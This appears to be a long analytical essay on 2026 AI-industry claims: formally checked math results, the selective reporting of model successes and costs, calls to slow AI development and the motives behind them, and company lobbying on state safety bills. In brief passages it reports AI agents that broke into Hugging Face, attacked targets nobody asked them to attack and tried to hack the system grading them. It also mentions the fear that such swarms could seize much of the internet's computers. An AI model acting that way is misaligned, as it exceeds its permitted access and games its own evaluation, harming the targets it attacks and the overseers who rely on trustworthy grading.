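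A mathematician's written proof leaves out steps that an expert can supply, so a reviewer has to understand the argument and may miss a gap. A Lean proof includes every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the last by fixed rules. The reader doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof. Similarly, if a stranger claims that 8,051 is not a prime number and gives the factors 83 and 97, anyone can check the claim by multiplying them. A false statement has almost no chance of passing Lean's check, so passing it gives a very large likelihood ratio in favor of the statement, even when the author has every reason to exaggerate.

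Lean's check applies only to the formal statement, though, so somebody has to confirm that it matches the original problem. If a careless translation adds the condition that some number is both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof of almost anything about that number, because no such number exists. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point about the ten August results and added that mathematicians must still judge whether a result matters.

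A proof does not show how many other problems the model failed to solve. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that OpenAI had admitted to unsuccessful attempts on other major problems but had not disclosed how many. It suggested fixing a list of open problems in advance and counting every failure.

Epoch AI published such a test a month later in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom chose 68 problems that he considered important and difficult and that nobody had solved as of August. Each model had one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof that passed an automatic check in Lean. The checker rejects submissions that prove a different statement or rely on unapproved assumptions. A pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1,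 solved none.

With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five problems. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. A company could truthfully publish only the five proofs and the cost of the successful attempts, which would make the model look perhaps a hundred times cheaper than it was.

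Astra's score of two out of 68 may understate its mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be far more work than finding it. The May disproof was 18 pages long, but its Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Even so, Epoch AI's result supports the claim that AI can solve serious open problems. It also shows that this model rarely did so when someone else chose the problems.

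### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. This time it gave some idea of how often the model failed. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant. If each family answers one of those problems, the published results cover about 9% of them.

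That percentage is difficult to interpret without the list of unsolved problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked OpenAI to publish that list, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November. Some mathematicians also suspect that the model generated many of the questions itself, because they are so specific. If it did, it could have favoured questions it was able to answer.

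About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others to repair proofs, clarify assumptions or correct citations. OpenAI credited its own audit with finding the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, whereas Infobae credited outside experts.

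OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%, but this counts only the errors found within a day. Few people had read the manuscripts by then, and some are very hard to read. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and a few of the proofs to contain errors that may be serious. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He thought only seven were relevant, and found only one with a formal check. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

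OpenAI described the collection as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. It also said it had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians, but a hurried reader could easily miss that the group had not endorsed the findings.

The best later evidence comes from Bloom's list of 68 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October, many in OpenAI's release. Bloom had picked the problems for their difficulty and OpenAI had no say in the choice, so the solved problems are hard to dismiss as easy questions that nobody had bothered to answer.

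### When the proof and the paper differ

OpenAI's most famous result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. There is a $1 million Millennium Prize for settling whether their solutions can break down. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its model had found a case in which they do, and supplied a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned little from it because the paper was so hard to follow.

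OpenAI presented the Lean code as a formal version of the results in the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found that the two did not match. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that at one step the paper claims an estimate that needs four additional derivatives, while the Lean result uses five. Needing more derivatives makes the Lean result weaker, so the Lean check doesn't establish what the paper claims.

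Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the main result stands and the error was presenting one proof as a check on the other. Separately, Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the solution seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole.

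Outsiders cannot yet test OpenAI's next claim of this kind. On 26 October the company announced that its model had proved part of another Millennium Prize problem, on the Yang–Mills theory that underlies much of particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee sensibly wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

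### Who made the discovery

Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. The Lean proof cannot settle who deserves the credit, because it would be equally valid wherever the ideas came from.

The same difficulty can arise in other sciences. Suppose a company announced that its model had "helped to discover" an enzyme. The phrase would be true whether the model had the decisive idea or only tidied up other people's work. A laboratory could test whether the enzyme behaved as described, but outsiders would need a full record of what the scientists told the model, and when, to judge how much the model contributed.

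### How often the claims held

Outsiders found no invented capability in these cases. They confirmed the gain in Mythos Preview's abilities and both of Astra's scores, and most of the mathematics they have been able to check appears to be right. The clear exceptions are the three withdrawn manuscripts and those of the 14 revised ones that had faulty proofs. Elsewhere, the errors were in how results were described. A literature search was described as having "found solutions," a score with memory was presented beside one without it, and a Lean proof was presented as a check on a paper that it did not match.

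This record is a reason to believe a developer's specific, checkable results, and to be more cautious about its explanation of why they matter. The record is weaker evidence about claims that outsiders cannot check. AISI could test Mythos early because Anthropic gave it access, and OpenAI chose which proofs to release. Companies are unlikely to volunteer for tests they expect to fail, and they have more reason to be careful when they know someone like Bloom will read the announcement. No such outside reader can yet check a figure like Anthropic's 26%, and its meaning depends on what "leads" means.

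## The 2026 calls to slow down and the dispute over motive

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly asked for slower AI development, or for the means to slow it. An outsider can check what each speaker asked for, what they promised to do if nobody joined them, and how well their conduct fits the motives that critics and defenders attribute to them, though nobody can test a request the way the AI Security Institute tested Mythos.

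### From an option to pause to a call for pacing

Anthropic made its first proposal in *When AI builds itself*, within days of submitting its confidential draft prospectus on 1 June. It thought the world would benefit from an option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, but it did not ask anyone to use that option yet. Anthropic expected to slow or pause its own development if the other leading developers did the same and there was a way to verify that they had.

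Anthropic admitted that this would be hard to arrange. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. An agreement would also have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. One laboratory could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought a pause by one company would achieve much less, because it would change who was in front without starting a wider public discussion.

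In a post a few days later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could slow development when necessary. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* described the proposal as somewhat at odds with the post's goals, which included building an automated AI researcher.

In July, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Inc. Russia, 1,178 people signed it, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support international work on mechanisms for slowing development if it became necessary. Like Anthropic's June proposal, it did not call for a slowdown itself. OpenAI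 and Anthropic both backed the letter.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of agents at Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

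He proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised to match that commitment.

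The later statements added more specific requests and a few more promises:

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Request to others | What the speaker promised to do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | A verifiable way to slow or pause | Research and hold discussions on how to build one |
| 28 July | 1,178 employees | US support for a way to slow down | Nothing, since they do not run the companies |
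| 12 September | Amodei | Joint limits on pace, first among democracies | Admit embedded evaluators |
| 14 September | Altman | Shared standards and a federal framework | Admit evaluators and write safety cases before major training runs |
| 30 November | Amodei | A US law with speed limits on self-improvement | Delay one training run and wait 14 days before using new models to improve later ones |
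| 30 November | OpenAI | Shared limits on how far AI may surpass people | Publish its progress on one measure of capability |

In September, neither chief executive promised to slow down by a specific amount. Evaluators could help verify a slowdown, but admitting them does not itself slow development. Altman wrote in a thread that "pacing" did not mean "stopping", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He accepted that safety work would make progress slower than it could be, and said companies need not wait for a new law or an exemption from competition rules.

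Musk's endorsement was narrower than the headlines suggested. He thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's first worry, because a laboratory can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. This appears to conflict with Anthropic's June statement that it expected to join a verified pause. The two are compatible if Amodei objects only to a pause that leaves China out. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support one that included everybody. Until Amodei answers, outsiders do not know what Anthropic would do if its own conditions were met.

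### Danger as advertising

Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the American housing crash of 2008, called the September appeals self-serving. Dnews' *Οικονομικά συμφέροντα πίσω από τις εκκλήσεις για φρένο στην AI;* lists his reasons. He thinks chatbots will never become AGI, so there is nothing to slow down. He also argues that competitors are catching up and that a slowdown favours whoever is ahead. In his view, share sales need publicity, which a company attracts by calling itself dangerously powerful, and companies can present an unavoidable slowdown as a choice.

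Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had made a similar accusation days earlier. *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* (Huang and Isaac) reports that he said laboratories were emphasising security because they planned to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. Jensen Huang has an interest too, since a slowdown could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

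Calling a model powerful could help advertise it, but the warnings also included claims that models disobey instructions, which do not flatter the product. A company that wants an agent to manage its accounts would be put off by a story about agents attacking the wrong targets and tampering with their own assessment. Amodei made that story central to his essay and added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. His biggest competitor was mainly responsible, though, so the story could still make Anthropic look like the safer supplier.

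The theory also fits poorly with the muted tone of Anthropic's prospectus, which is written for investors, and with the timing of share sales. *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Altman ruled out a share sale in 2026 because the current focus on safety made this an "ill-advised moment". A company that issued warnings to raise its share price would have little reason to delay selling shares. Burry replied that delay strengthens the impression of a technology so powerful that it needs extraordinary precautions. But if his theory fits both a sale and a delay, neither is evidence for it.

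Anthropic's warnings evidently did not scare investors away. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion and began trading on 19 November. That valuation is nearly 50% higher than the top of the price range had implied nine days earlier. The sale's success does not show that the warnings raised the price, but since they did Anthropic little harm with investors, they deserve little extra credit as statements against interest.

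Amodei's own November essay provides good evidence for a milder version of the advertising theory. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why, so that those companies will copy the practice. This may well improve the industry, but his account also implies that a reputation for caution helps Anthropic hire scarce researchers, even if talk of danger is a poor way to sell its product.

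### Protection from competitors

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Donald Trump, told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". He argued that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, and that demanding their preferred regulation first would look like blackmail. Vice President JD Vance had raised a similar suspicion in Paris in February 2025, saying governments should ask who benefits when a massive incumbent requests safety rules.

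Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the leading laboratories "a cartel by any other name". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that regulation would impose costs that only rich, established companies could meet. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse".

Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on who else has to slow down. Suppose a leading company is six months ahead of a follower and both advance at the same rate. If only the leader halves its pace, the follower catches up in a year. If a rule halves the pace of both, the follower needs a year instead of six months to reach the leader's current position. A leading company that wanted protection would therefore insist that everyone slow down.

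A company that sincerely feared catastrophe would also insist that its competitors slow down with it. Suppose two laboratories both believe that racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If one slowed down alone, the risk would fall to 9%, and if both did, it would fall to 5%. Either might refuse to ruin its business for one percentage point and still sincerely want the joint slowdown. Senator John Cornyn told developers that they were free to slow down but that their competitors would not. The demand for collective action that Sacks finds suspicious is therefore about equally likely to come from a sincere company as from a cynical one. His challenge is stronger when a company could substantially reduce the risk by itself at moderate cost but declines to do so.

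The leading laboratories have a commercial motive to restrict competitors. After the Chinese model Kimi K3 was released for anyone to download, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic foresight, said that such models could undermine the leading laboratories' business. Altman conceded in July that some people might, knowingly or not, be using real risks to argue for concentrating control in a few companies. He said the hardest part was finding a way to slow down that would not look like collusion or let the largest developers use regulation to shut out competitors.

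Better evidence that the companies want to protect their own position would be support for terms that help incumbents without making anyone safer, such as a federal law that overrides stricter state laws or immunity from lawsuits for companies that comply. In his November essay, Amodei opposes both. He wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care. Altman's statement that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption also counts against the theory, although it fits Amodei's second step less well, since Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support. An essay takes little effort to write, so what the companies ask for in actual bills is a stronger test.

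The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China and stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs. Both measures would hinder some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. China's Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, saw the essay as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. But someone who sincerely feared an authoritarian government controlling powerful AI would want these measures too.

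Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed to Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Meta can afford almost any regulation, so it should have welcomed the rules if they only protected large companies from small ones. His position fits better with a version of the theory in which a slowdown protects the current leaders, because Meta is trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. He may also believe that each company can judge its own models, and the delay gives that view some support.

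### Distraction and the cost of the race

Some critics think that companies talk about extinction to draw attention away from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. If so, the warnings should avoid problems that a regulator could act on today, but the main example in the 2026 warnings was an attack on a real company, and Amodei's list of risks included cyberattacks and economic disruption. The theory better explains what he left out, since an essay about the pace of research can get a week of news coverage without mentioning copyright. But someone who thought catastrophe more urgent might write the same essay, so the omission reveals little about his motive.

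Another theory is that the companies want relief from the cost of competing. They have borrowed heavily and promised enormous sums for data centres, and an agreed slowdown might let them all spend less without losing their positions. Burry similarly suggests that they are presenting an unavoidable slowdown as a choice. If he is right, we would expect companies to call for a slowdown when they are short of money or computing power.

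Anthropic's accounts do not support this explanation for its first proposal, the June paper, which it published in a quarter of very fast growth and an operating profit. The explanation fits the September essay better, because growth slowed in that quarter and the company made an operating loss. But a slower pace would not cancel Anthropic's long-term spending commitments, and could make it harder to earn the revenue to pay for them.

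OpenAI openly admits to a version of this motive. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes OpenAI's essay of 30 November, which argues that shared standards would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind and cites the competitive disadvantage caused by the company's own pause in September. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out that commercial rivals rarely hold back, and cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The motive is compatible with real fear, since a company that feared its own technology would have good reason to want that pressure removed. It becomes suspect if the company saves money during a slowdown and does no more safety work.

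### Scott Alexander's case for sincerity

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls the theories that companies warn about AI for advertising, distraction or regulatory capture "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be very stupid. Alexander, a blogger, has long taken the danger seriously and helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about it.

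Alexander's outside experts include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun. Hinton put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Alexander describes neither man as affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked for Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak about the danger. LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, is not worried. Three people are too few to show how opinion varies with employment, but LeCun's case shows that having a company to promote does not always lead someone to warn about AI.

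The resignations are stronger evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, and accused both his former employers of "gambling with our lives". Their actions roughly meet Spence's condition for an informative signal. Shares are worth less to someone who expects a catastrophe before he can enjoy the money, so a believer gives up less by leaving than someone who is pretending. Some may also have had other reasons to leave. The most worried employees are the most likely to leave, so their estimates are not typical of the staff. Still, the departures make it hard to believe that the fear was invented for marketing.

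Agreement from outside experts helps show whether the danger is real more than why a company warns about it. A burglar alarm company may quote burglary figures that the police confirm, and still do so to sell alarms. If independent experts already say that AI is dangerous, a listener should give their opinion more weight than the company's and learn only a little more when the company agrees. Even the outside experts' opinions are not fully independent of one another, because many of them know each other and read the same arguments.

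Alexander's evidence about the leaders' past is strongest for Amodei. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he had no job in technology, Amodei took part in a long recorded debate about how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing AI organisations could cooperate on safety. He also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who outlined a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking Hedley how the company would raise more money. Amodei's 2026 plan is quite similar to Hedley's outline, so he did not invent it for Anthropic's share sale.

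Altman also voiced his fear early, writing in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026) reports that he rejected a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. Amodei also thinks that slowing down made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Since both men held their fear throughout, it cannot by itself explain their new support for slowing down in 2026.

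Both men point to new events. TechCrunch, as relayed by Inc. Russia, holds that the Hugging Face attack influenced Altman, and Altman said that no earlier incident had affected him so strongly. But in June, before the attack, he and Pachocki had already proposed a body that could slow development. The faster progress that Amodei describes fits the dates better than the attack does.

*OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within a single fortnight that month, both companies published warnings, released their most powerful models so far and filed confidential papers for a share sale. This timing is only weak evidence for the theory that the warnings were advertising, because rapid progress could produce the same pattern. Progress makes a company more valuable, which is a good reason to sell shares, and it also gives frightened people more reason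 to speak.

Amodei's early sincerity suggests that he probably believes what he writes, but it does not explain why he published it in September 2026 or why the proposal has the terms it has. A sincere person can emphasise the beliefs that help his company and say less about the others without noticing. Once he runs a company, he also has reasons to think that its success is good for the world. His old statements are evidence of what he believes, but the terms of the proposal are better evidence of whose interests it serves.

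Ghaffary and Metz reported in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* that, before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other laboratories. This is some evidence that he did not consider the warnings mere publicity, since a leader who did might have told his staff to ignore them. But a chief executive knows that such meetings leak, and many of his employees wanted a slowdown, so he had reason to say this whatever he believed.

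Alexander's claim that the plots would be bad strategy is persuasive when applied to lobbying. A company that tells the public its product might kill everyone invites hostile laws and lawsuits, and gives its critics something to quote for years. The September appeals also got a poor reception from the people with power to act on them. Trump rejected a slowdown within days because he wanted to stay ahead of China, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*.

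But a strategy's riskiness does not prove that nobody chose it, since companies make bad decisions. The argument is also weaker against the milder advertising theory, because a reputation for caution has helped Anthropic recruit and did not stop it from selling shares on excellent terms. Alexander's case makes a deliberate hoax very unlikely, but sincere people may still have chosen proposals that also suited their companies.

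### What the survey of researchers adds

To show that concern extends beyond the companies, Alexander cites a survey by Grace and colleagues for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. They questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

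The survey dates from 2024, before the systems and incidents that prompted the 2026 calls. Alexander guesses that the figures would be higher now, which is plausible but untested. He also does not compare these researchers with company employees who answered the same questions, so the survey is stronger evidence for his claim that outsiders are worried than for his claim that they are as worried as employees.

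Alexander gives no response rate, and in the group's 2023 survey only about 15% of the researchers contacted replied. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. If 55% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, but worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the true share would be about 38%. The result also depends on wording. In the 2023 survey, the share who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51% between versions of the question.

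Even 38% would be remarkable concern for a technical field, and far too high for a few companies' publicity to explain easily. But the respondents are experts in building AI, and nobody has a verifiable record of forecasting human extinction. The survey is good evidence that concern is common among researchers who have no AI company to promote, but much weaker evidence about the size of the risk.

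### Sincere, but the wrong person to set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he says but still objects to his plan. Karpf, who has analysed technology executives' manifestos for years, thinks that Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public". He argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already follows many of the practices it wants the government to require, and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. Outsiders who agree with him can ask who should have the authority to set the pace, and who could stop Anthropic from changing its mind, without settling what Amodei feels.

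Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. The September essay asks governments to require embedded evaluators at other leading companies, and the November essay says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. But Karpf is right that a voluntary promise depends on the company's continued goodwill. Altman has also warned about one laboratory ending up with too much power, so Anthropic's critics are not alone in that concern.

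A larger group made a harsher accusation on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation and pursuing power recklessly. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) reported at least 80 signatories, and *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) counted about 430 by the following evening.

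The signatories disagree deeply about AI. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to stop the race to superintelligence, while the entrepreneur Guillaume Verdon is a prominent advocate of faster progress. Both can sign because the statement is about the gap between Anthropic's reputation and its conduct, not about how fast AI should advance. The range of views among the signatories is therefore not evidence for any one theory of motive. Some signatories lead or helped to found AI companies, so they have interests of their own.

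The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, is harder to dismiss as a competitor or as a sceptic about the danger. In 2023 it organised a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which Amodei and Altman both signed. It has good reason to welcome a sincere warning from a developer, and it announced its support for the new statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), but it still concluded that Anthropic's conduct does not match its message. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a careful company has to stay at the frontier to influence the others. Whether that defence holds depends on what Anthropic does when caution would put it at a disadvantage, so evidence that its leaders are sincere cannot settle the question.

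## What the companies asked of lawmakers

Outsiders can check the companies' public calls for regulation against their letters to legislators, the amendments they requested and the candidates they funded.

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to withdraw the licence. The next month *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the draft EU AI Act, arguing that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because OpenAI had made its argument in September 2022, about a much weaker model, and Altman wanted licences only above some level of capability. But the European law was well advanced and his licensing agency was only an idea, so the lobbying was more likely than the testimony to affect what OpenAI had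 to do.

### Positions on state bills

Most of the later evidence comes from the states, because Congress did not pass a general law on AI safety. The companies' positions often changed as lawmakers amended the bills:

| Bill | Main changes by lawmakers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Limited the state's power to sue before any harm | Asked for changes, then gave qualified support | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Both opposed it |
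| California SB 53 (2025) | Dropped outside audits and cut the top fine | Endorsed it late in the session | Did not endorse it | Neither endorsed it |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Moved closer to SB 53 and cut fines | Thought it too broad, then welcomed the final version | Welcomed the final version | An alliance co-founded by Meta opposed it |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Delayed its start and ruled out new civil liability | Endorsed it and negotiated amendments | Endorsed it | A trade group with Google as a partner opposed it |
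| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Removed a liability shield from SB 813 | Endorsed both in August | Endorsed both in September | Technology trade groups opposed them |

SB 1047 was the most demanding of these bills. According to The Hill, it would have required safety testing before release and held developers accountable for potential harm. Anthropic asked the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, to change it so that the state would sue mainly after a disaster instead of punishing poor precautions in advance, and to drop a new regulatory division. Wiener made several of the changes. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

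Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, mainly required large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly. The version Anthropic backed was weaker than earlier ones, one of which had required an annual outside audit. Late amendments had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept developers' summaries of the risks from internal use confidential (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

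OpenAI did not publicly oppose SB 53, but in August 2025 its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom about AI regulation. AI News reports that he urged the governor, without naming the bill, not to pass rules that might drive start-ups out of California. He also wanted the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, which would have spared OpenAI a separate set of duties in California.

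When Newsom signed SB 53, Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had not endorsed it. A year later, Lehane (2026) listed it among the laws that OpenAI "has supported" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. This could be true of OpenAI's position since the signing, but a reader would probably take it to mean that the company helped the bill pass.

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed Illinois's SB 315 even though it includes the outside audit that California had dropped, so the companies' support did not simply increase as the bills became weaker. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first US law to require such an audit. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that Chamber of Progress, a trade group that lists Google as a partner, asked legislators to reject the bill, arguing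 that it would force companies to expose sensitive systems.

OpenAI's support for SB 813 and AB 1405 is weaker evidence of its intentions, because the company announced it on 9 September 2026, after both bills had passed the legislature. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* puts the announcement hours before Newsom signed them, while The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* dates the signing to the day before the announcement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), prepared for a hearing on 1 July, lists neither company as a registered supporter.

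An early endorsement is stronger evidence because the company risks more by making it. Suppose a law would cost a company $50 million. If endorsing the bill in committee raises its chance of passage from 40% to 50%, the endorsement has an expected cost of $5 million. If the company waits until the bill reaches the governor and raises the chance from 98% to 99%, the expected cost is $500,000, for much the same publicity.

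### Reasons for opposing bills with shared aims

Anthropic mainly objected that SB 1047 was too prescriptive. Amodei told KQED that there was "a good idea at the heart of it", but that precise tests would soon be out of date. His prediction is plausible, since the tests developers used in 2024 were of little use for the models of 2026. The objection is also consistent with Anthropic's later support for SB 53, which let each developer write its own safety framework.

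OpenAI objected to the state bill on the grounds that safety rules should come from the federal government. But in March 2025 it proposed that the federal government override state AI laws and offer companies a voluntary framework, which Fortune (2025) reports would not set rules. If OpenAI had opposed the state bill only because it wanted the same duties at the national level, it would have asked for those duties. It did ask for mandatory rules in 2026, but by then it had spent more than a year seeking something weaker.

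Trade groups gave a more technical reason for opposing audits. In a letter against AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations wrote that auditors needed recognised standards, credentials and penalties for misconduct, and that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent". Their concern was reasonable, because a bad audit can give false assurance. But AB 1405 set up a register of auditors with rules on their conduct, and SB 813 set up a commission to write the standards. The Chamber also opposed SB 813 unless legislators amended it, partly because it doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about every industry. TechNet, another trade group, feared that California's standards would conflict with those of other states.

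Each objection may be sincere, but together they leave a state no obvious place to start regulating. An objection is more believable when the company names a version of the bill it would accept and then supports that version. Anthropic came fairly close to this with SB 1047. The trade groups had asked for a system to oversee auditors but resisted both bills that would have created one.

### Money for candidates

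Unlike letters about a particular bill, donations show whom a company or its leaders want to write the next one. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political committee that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also funds. The committee campaigns for one national framework in place of differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Its advertisements attacked his earlier work for the data company Palantir, not his AI law.

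The Brockmans gave their own money, so the donation is weaker evidence about OpenAI's policy than a company payment would be. Still, OpenAI lists the RAISE Act among the laws it has supported, while its president helped fund a campaign against the law's author. Other legislators considering a similar bill could reasonably give the campaign more weight than the list.

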